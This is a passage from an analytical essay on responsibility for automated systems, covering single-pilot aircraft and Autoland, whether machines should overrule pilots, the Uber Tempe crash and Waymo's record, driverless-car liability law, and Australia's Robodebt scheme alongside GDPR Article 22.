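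The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, said the European study validated its concerns but was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots on every flight deck. Jason Ambrosi, president of the American pilots' union ALPA, said in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that "passengers didn't sign up to lose that". The unions also have jobs to protect, but the study supports their main safety argument.

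### Emergency automatic landing

Some small aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot cannot. A passenger can start the best-known system, Garmin's Autoland, by pressing a button, or it can start by itself when it determines that the pilot is unable to fly. Rutten and colleagues could not establish how such systems determine this.

Once active, Autoland selects an airport within range based on factors such as distance, fuel, weather, terrain and runway length. It announces the emergency by radio, flies to the airport, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Screens show what is happening to the passengers, who need no flying skill but do not choose the destination. A pilot who recovers can switch the system off.

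Autoland's first full use in a real emergency, in December 2025, began automatically, although an article in the magazine FLYING states that a human has to turn the system on. A Beechcraft King Air had lost cabin pressure over Colorado with two pilots and no passengers on board. Autoland took over, broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the plane near Denver. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and the operator said they had decided to leave the system on.

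The landing is good evidence that the equipment works outside a test programme. It is weaker evidence about the situation passengers fear most, in which no pilot can step in, because two capable pilots were aboard. It also shows that the system can be wrong about a pilot's condition, although the mistake did no harm because the pilots could have cancelled the landing.

An airliner with one pilot would need far more than this. According to Rutten and colleagues' SiPO report, it would have to detect almost instantly if the pilot became incapacitated near the ground, and then complete or abandon a take-off, choose an airport and land. So the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it and decide what to do when something unforeseen happened. Bainbridge warned about combining these two tasks in 1983, and a lone pilot would have no colleague to share them with.

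### Deciding in advance about people on the ground

When an automated aircraft selects a landing site, it also determines who is at risk if it crashes. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, told FLYING that designers would need to program an "ethical ordering" that puts human life first, then animals, then property. In his example, a damaged aircraft that could land in a car park beside a school, in a field of animals or on an empty road would choose the road.

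The ordering settles this example easily because one option appears to endanger nobody on the ground. It is less helpful when every option puts some people at risk. Suppose an aircraft with four people on board can reach two runways:

| | Town runway | Rural airstrip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all four on board die | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that a crash kills ten people on the ground | 0.1% | 0% |
| Expected deaths on board | 0.04 | 0.20 |
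| Expected deaths on the ground | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.20 |

These invented figures illustrate the choice a designer has to make. If every death counts equally, the aircraft should land in the town. But the people on the ground did not choose to fly and gain nothing from the flight. A designer who thought a bystander's death more than 16 times as bad as a passenger's would send the aircraft to the airstrip. Fisher's ordering does not help the designer choose between the two groups, because both come under "human life".

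Luuk van Dijk, founder of Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight control systems, objected that nobody should build a system that has to choose whom to kill every time it lands. He argued that a machine can avoid most such dilemmas by keeping an emergency plan ready throughout the flight. This is a good reason to plan early, but the plan still needs a rule for comparing landing sites, and a rule based only on the runway and the weather gives no weight to people on the ground.

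Wisk Aero, an American company developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, plans to have a person on the ground monitor the flight and direct where it goes. Its head of autonomy, Jonathan Lovegren, told FLYING that the aircraft would make immediate safety decisions itself, using fixed rules that engineers had worked out beforehand. The ground operator could therefore decide to divert the flight, but probably could not make decisions needed within seconds.

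### Germanwings 9525

Automatic landing is easiest to justify when the pilot is unable to object. The co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 was able to fly and intended to crash. On 24 March 2015, the Airbus A320 was on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out, set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet and let the aircraft descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

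The autopilot followed the co-pilot's instructions. Flight-envelope protection did not help, because an aircraft can descend steadily into a mountain without stalling or exceeding its limits. The captain could not enter the cockpit because of the reinforced door, which airlines had fitted to keep hijackers out.

After the crash, EASA recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks. In May 2026 it restored the original advice, mainly because a pilot left alone might become incapacitated, according to its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026). On a Lufthansa flight in 2024, for example, the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. The second person can be a cabin crew member, who sits away from the controls and can open the door.

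This safeguard does not let a machine overrule a pilot. It would work well if the remaining pilot collapsed, but a flight attendant might not recognise a deliberate descent in time or be able to stop it. The advice is not binding, and regulators may accept another arrangement that an airline shows to be equally safe. If airlines followed the advice during eMCO, someone would have to sit with the lone pilot for the whole rest period, which would reduce the saving in staff.

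### Should a machine ever overrule the pilot?

A system that could take control from the Germanwings co-pilot might have saved everyone on board. The aircraft descended for several minutes towards terrain that a computer with a map could have identified. Some F-16 fighters have a similar system, which automatically pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash into the ground. The pilot can override it, however, so a pilot who meant to crash could still do so.

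The central difficulty is whether the pilot should be able to cancel an automated intervention. An intervention the pilot can cancel protects against illness, confusion and distraction, but not against a pilot who intends to crash the plane. Taking away the pilot's ability to cancel it would leave nobody on board able to correct a software error. The two 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous it is when software acts on false data and the crew cannot stop it in time.

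The case for a system that pilots cannot cancel depends partly on how often it would take control by mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pilot deliberately crashes one flight in 100 million and the system prevents nine out of ten of these crashes. It would save 0.9 flights per 100 million. If it also wrongly took control once in 10 million flights, and one in ten of those errors was fatal, it would destroy one flight per 100 million, slightly more than it saved. Because deliberate crashes are so rare, even a very reliable system could do more harm than good.

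Control from the ground would add a person who could judge whether the pilot or the computer was at fault. It might also let controllers land a hijacked aircraft. But an attacker who broke into the radio link could threaten many aircraft without boarding any of them. Rutten and colleagues cite recent jamming and falsification of satellite navigation signals as evidence that aviation is already vulnerable. The ground operator could also be bored, overloaded or malicious, so remote control, like the reinforced door, would protect passengers only if the right person controlled it.

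The pilots' unions ECA and IFALPA also argue, in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, that experienced pilots can find solutions outside a computer's decision rules, and that pilots must be able to override any automation fed by AI. US Airways flight 1549 is the obvious example. Both its engines failed after a bird strike in 2009, and the pilots landed it on the Hudson River. Everyone survived. A system that refused to let pilots descend away from a runway could have made that landing impossible.

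Famous rescues are a biased sample because they leave out the times when a pilot's improvisation made an emergency worse. The crew of flight 447 also had full control of their aircraft, but they misunderstood what it was doing. The Hudson landing is a strong reason to let pilots override the machine in situations its designers did not foresee, but it does not show that pilots generally make better decisions.

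On this evidence, a machine should take over when a pilot does not respond, and a capable pilot should be able to take control back, just as a pilot may refuse a dangerous collision-avoidance order. The case for a system that no pilot can cancel is much weaker. Designers could require two pilots to agree before cancelling an emergency pull-up, which would stop one pilot from crashing the aircraft alone, but this would not be possible with only one pilot on board. The rule would also need an exception for when one of the two was unconscious or locked out, and that exception would be hard to make safe.

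Any system that overrides the pilot would affect who is responsible. ECA and IFALPA argue that as long as pilots are accountable for the outcome, they must keep a matching degree of control. They also warn that unclear liability could lead people to protect themselves instead of choosing the safest action. If the pilot in command tried to take back control, the computer did not return it, and the aircraft crashed, it would be unfair to hold the pilot responsible for that part of the flight. The people who designed, approved and chose to use the system would be responsible.

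## Driverless cars: from a safety driver to no driver

Driverless cars put bystanders at risk as well as passengers. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with one. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising it.

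Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and Arizona law required her to give way. Her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement. She took a risk with ordinary traffic, but nobody had asked her or anyone else in Tempe to take part in a test. Arizona's governor had allowed automated cars by executive order in 2015, and companies did not have to apply for permission.

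### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The final report on the crash, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her from then on:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
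| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; car holds back from braking for one second |
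| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It therefore registered her steady walk across the road as a series of objects that were standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian.

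Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its safety drivers often encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained the drivers using dummies that moved like pedestrians. It had prepared them for a hazard that its software handled badly, so it was relying on them to respond to jaywalkers.

### Why the car did not brake

When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid Herzberg only by braking harder than Uber allowed. The limit was 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. Uber had also programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, in case the detection was false or the driver took over. The car did not warn Vasquez when that delay began.

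After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Like the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, Uber's design traded false alarms against late responses. But Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to reduce the speed and severity of an unavoidable collision, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A standard XC90 has collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off during automated driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research,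 a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. These changes let both systems run together, so Uber could probably have kept this protection from the start.

### The driver's distraction and the company's part in it

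While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She last looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. Her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said the programme was on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that she was watching her personal phone.

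An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. The investigators therefore named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

Until autumn 2017, two people sat in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, in the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them.

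Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails, as Bainbridge had warned. Vasquez chose to look away and deserves some of the blame, but Uber had evidence that its drivers did this and still relied on one of them to prevent a death. It is therefore odd to treat the company's part as secondary.

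### Who faced charges

Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide whether to bring charges. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The NTSB adopted its final report eight months later.

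Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor said that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

Vasquez is only a partial example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by doing what she had agreed to do. But only she was prosecuted, not Uber. In Paris, a court convicted Airbus and Air France over flight 447 even though the crew had made mistakes. Since Polk gave no reasons for not charging Uber, it is hard to tell whether Arizona law or the evidence led to the different result.

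### Waymo's record with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. They are at Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation, which means they can do all the driving under certain conditions without human supervision. A car in an unusual situation can request information from a remote worker, but no driver is on board to brake at the last moment. The company therefore cannot rely on an inattentive safety driver to make up for software that fails to recognise a pedestrian.

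By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 |
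| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 36 |

The comparison counts every crash in which a Waymo car made contact, regardless of fault, and includes injuries to people outside the car. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

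Because people do not report every crash, Waymo also assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. This assumption raises the human drivers' rate to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without it, the human drivers' rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The comparison for serious injuries does not include this adjustment.

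The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally tell the police. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The injury figure is probably more reliable, because the researchers had to judge which minor crashes a person would have reported.

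These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on ordinary city streets than the drivers around them. But those drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The data do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. There is also no reliable comparison for deaths alone, because deaths are too rare. American drivers are involved in a little more than one death per 100 million miles, and that rate would mean only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

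The other important gap is freeways. Waymo leaves them out of the comparison because its cars had driven too few miles on them.

### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had already taken corrective action over construction zones, but its cars had kept entering them.

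Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The suspension was the second in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. It does not apply to city streets.

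Waymo's safety record does not resolve the DMV's concern about freeway construction zones, because the record covers city streets. The people most at risk in a closed freeway lane are construction workers, who hardly feature in city-street statistics. Human drivers also enter construction zones, but without knowing how often, it is impossible to say whether Waymo's cars do so more. The DMV did not need that comparison to act, because Waymo had tried and failed to fix a dangerous fault, and it could keep its cars off freeways with little loss to anyone while it tried again.

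Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in the same place, as three did in this incident, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones is little evidence that the next driver will. The advantage of shared software is that one order can take a whole fleet off the freeway, and one successful repair can correct every car.

### Who answers when there is no driver

Traffic law generally assumes that a car has a driver who can be at fault. Britain, California and the European Union have changed different parts of that assumption.

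#### Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" if the government has authorised the car to drive itself without supervision. Prosecutors cannot charge that person over how the car drives while the system is on. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and must take over if the car signals for it and allows enough time, after which the protection ends.

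A company called the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for keeping the car driving safely and legally. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it. Regulators can fine these companies or withdraw their permission. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if the deception leads to a death or serious injury.

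The Act spares people who use authorised cars the worst part of Vasquez's job, which was taking the blame for a car that drove itself. Passengers cannot be blamed for how a car drives unless it needs constant watching, in which case it still has a driver. This protection does not cover prototypes, so a safety driver in a British trial is in much the same legal position as Vasquez was.

The Act also sets a more demanding standard than Waymo's comparison with average drivers. The government must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A car could be safer than the average driver and still fall short of the Act's standard, because the average includes drunk drivers. Most of the scheme is not yet in force. The government aims to complete it in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services coming earlier.

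#### California

Police in California used to be unable to write a ticket for a moving violation if the car had no driver. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only contact the company.

Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice goes to the DMV, which can investigate and restrict the company's permit. It does not carry an automatic fine.

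This makes more sense than copying the human system. A fine of a few hundred dollars may change how a person drives, but it means little to a large company. The freeway ban shows that the DMV's control over permits is much more powerful than a fine. A notice is useful mainly if it helps the department see a pattern before someone is hurt.

#### The European Union

The EU has dealt with compensation in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

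The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or as a later update. If defective software injures someone, the manufacturer must pay even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The injured person does not have to have bought or used the product, so a pedestrian can claim.

Claimants must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This could be very hard for a family trying to find out why a car classified someone as a bicycle. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right, a court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The company can try to rebut this. It may also be able to argue that scientific knowledge at the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect,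 unless the country has excluded that defence.

These laws make it easier to hold a company to account, but they do not identify the engineer or manager who made the bad decision. The EU rules compensate victims without establishing who was to blame, and California's notices go to a manufacturer. Britain comes closest to personal responsibility, because its offences over safety information can extend to senior managers who were involved. Even there, an honest but reckless decision about when a car should brake may lead only to regulatory penalties against the company.

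### Can fewer injuries justify an imposed risk?

The main argument for removing the human driver is that fewer people will be hurt. Waymo cites a model from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. On this view, delay also leads to deaths, although nobody can identify which deaths an earlier release would have prevented.

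The argument is persuasive for a system that is already safer than the traffic it replaces, but it does not support what Uber did in Tempe. Nobody had shown that Uber's prototype was safer than a human driver, and the company had switched off a braking system that in some respects worked better than its own. Uber could have tested more carefully, with two people in each car, without giving up the technology.

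Fewer crashes per mile also do not guarantee fewer crashes overall, since cheap driverless taxis could lead people to travel more. Waymo says that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. The better test is what share of Waymo's own miles are additional, meaning that nobody would otherwise have travelled them by car. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, that share would have to exceed 82% for injury crashes to rise overall, which seems unlikely for a taxi service.

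Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from driverless cars, and this objection is harder to answer with crash totals. But human drivers do not ask pedestrians for consent either, and nobody could drive if every bystander had to agree. The objection is much stronger when automation makes a particular group less safe than before, because that group then bears more risk so that other people can benefit.

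The evidence suggests that driverless cars have made city streets safer for bystanders. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers under Waymo's benchmark. This reduction is larger than the one for injury crashes as a whole. It is also a better defence of the technology than the overall total, because pedestrians had no choice about sharing the streets with these cars.

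The seven crashes may still have involved people whom a human driver would have avoided. Herzberg was probably such a person, since an attentive driver would have had time to stop. Every safety measure has this problem to some extent. Airbags save many people but have killed a few, so a society that accepted no new victims would have to reject them. It matters more whether the new victims are spread by chance or belong to groups that the designers overlooked. Uber's software was especially dangerous to people who crossed away from crosswalks. Waymo's freeway errors threaten road workers, and a good average safety record for everyone else would be a poor justification to give a worker's family.

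A regulator can address much of this by approving each kind of road separately and checking whether the people most at risk there are safer than before. California came close to this approach when it banned Waymo from freeways but left it on city streets. The decision keeps the benefit where the evidence is strong, without exposing road workers to the risk while the company looks for a fix.

Public permission of this kind substitutes for individual consent, and it depends on good data. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for any other company, because American rules require companies to report their crashes but not how far their cars have driven. Without mileage figures, regulators cannot tell people who live on a test route whether the cars have made their street safer.

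## Robodebt and the legal right to a human decision

The Australian government took about four years to stop Robodebt, an automated scheme that claimed money back from people who had received social security benefits. By comparison, California barred Waymo from its freeways within a week of the Route 101 incident. Recipients could not avoid Robodebt, because no other government would pay them benefits. The scheme also reviewed several past years, so it included people who had stopped claiming. People who ignored its letters were more likely to be given a false debt.

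A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The report's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, so that support arrives when income falls. The tax office usually had only one total for each job, and the employer could report the dates of work as the whole financial year, even if the job was shorter. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income.

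Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.

| During the 13 fortnights on benefits | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
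|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Total benefit due | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |
| Total benefit paid | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,200 |

The department could add a 10% penalty, raising the claim to A$5,720, even though the person had reported their income correctly and owed nothing. Averaging also understates this person's wages in the first half of the year, but they were not claiming benefits then, so this does not reduce the false debt.

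Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that many recipients' earnings vary, particularly those of students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. Clarke, Michael and Abbas, who studied Robodebt as an information system, call averaging "inherently erroneous". That is too strong for people on a steady wage but fair for those with irregular work, who are the most likely to move on and off benefits.

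### Taking staff out of the decision

Before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with tax data for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers took the 20,000 or so most suspicious files a year, checked each one, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the tax figure was enough to raise a debt unless the recipient disproved it.

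Many recipients had no way to do that. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though it had told people on its own website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. Some recipients confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it.

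From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Its 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so it could have predicted that most would get an averaged debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had been given one, 76% of those in the online system. The government collected the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and hiring debt collectors.

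Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the final total was A$1.76 billion, claimed unlawfully from about 526,000 people, according to the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the Commission. The Commission also knew of a third death that appeared to result from one of the letters.

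Information Age reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the removal of human intervention "a key factor" in what went wrong. It explains the scale of the failure but not the error itself, because staff had handled the cases in a manual version the department ran in 2015. They had to apply the same unlawful rule, which relied on the tax figure when nobody replied. Colleen Taylor, a front-line worker, took her concerns to the head of the department, but the scheme continued.

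### Four years of warnings

In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, nevertheless prepared a Cabinet proposal in March 2015 that did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the policy department at first gave him only a newer legal opinion that supported averaging. He pressed for the 2014 advice and received it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. His report left out the question of legality and said the debts were accurate based on the information available. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

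Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where an independent member reviewed the case afresh. Several members set debts aside because income averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

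Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government stopped using averaged data alone to establish debts.

### Who was held responsible

The Robodebt software did what officials had designed it to do, and several of them had read advice that it might be unlawful. Nobody had lost control of it, so Robodebt did not create the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Responsibility was hard to assign because so many people had a part in the scheme. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, said that ministers had blamed one department, which blamed the other, which blamed its own staff.

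The Commission made findings against four former ministers, which Albanese, their political opponent, read out from its report:

- Scott Morrison, who approved the proposal as social services minister and later became prime minister, failed to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful.
- Alan Tudge abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.
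- Christian Porter "could not rationally have been satisfied" that the scheme was legal.
- Stuart Robert defended the debts with statistics that he knew could not be right.

Tudge's conduct is a variation on Elish's moral crumple zone. The online scheme often had no operator to blame, and the government's defenders cast suspicion on the people who had received debts.

The Royal Commission could not punish anyone, so it referred individuals to other bodies. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell had restarted averaging in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that the debts might be wrong. Renée Leon had told the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was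 "not uncertain", and had been slow to act on the Solicitor-General's advice. Both had left the public service, so neither could be sanctioned.

Leon had 13 breaches, one more than Campbell, although the Royal Commission found that Leon was the first to take steps to end the scheme. The number of breaches is therefore a poor guide to how much blame each person deserved.

The Royal Commission had also referred five officials and Morrison to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In 2026 the NACC found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the policy department while it prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors, because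 their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

It cleared the other four. Morrison had been referred over an allegation that he knowingly allowed Cabinet to be misled, Canberra Daily reports from the released referrals. The investigators instead held the departments responsible for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. This is compatible with the Royal Commission's finding against him, because a minister can fail in a duty to check without being corrupt. Morrison had good reason to ask what had changed, since he had signed a document saying that legislation would be needed and then took forward a proposal that said it would not.

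### The settlements

Recipients started a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later, on the day the trial was due to start. By then it had promised to cancel about A$1.76 billion in debts and refund the roughly A$751 million it had already collected. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* records that the government conceded it had no proper legal basis for the debts. The settlement added A$112 million, which reached recipients in 2022.

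The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that had not been available to the claimants. Their lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Michelle Rowland called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

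In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) approved the settlement on 23 June. The headnote to his judgment refers to "ministerial incompetence" and to misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that involves knowingly or recklessly abusing official power. Because the parties settled, no trial tested that claim against individual ministers.

The new settlement totals A$548.5 million including costs (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people registered for the compensation, which averages A$3,800 each. Parliament passed a bill in September to protect the payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that recipients should have the money before the end of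 the year. The firm that financed the litigation has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

SBS News puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so most of it is money the government never had a right to claim. The Royal Commission counted only the cost of running and winding back the scheme, minus what it saved, and found a net loss of about A$565 million. In the 2015 budget, the government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

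### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law addresses schemes like this more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A demand to repay a benefit has legal effects.

The right has three exceptions. An organisation may use a fully automated decision if:

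- the decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 sets no such minimum for decisions authorised by law, and lets the legislature choose the safeguards. Public benefits would normally come under that exception, so people who depend on the state get the least specific protection. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

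The EU's data protection authorities have issued guidance on how much a human must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Otherwise an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the computer produced. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

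The staff who averaged incomes by hand in 2015 would probably have failed this test too, if their instructions did not let them reject the tax figure.

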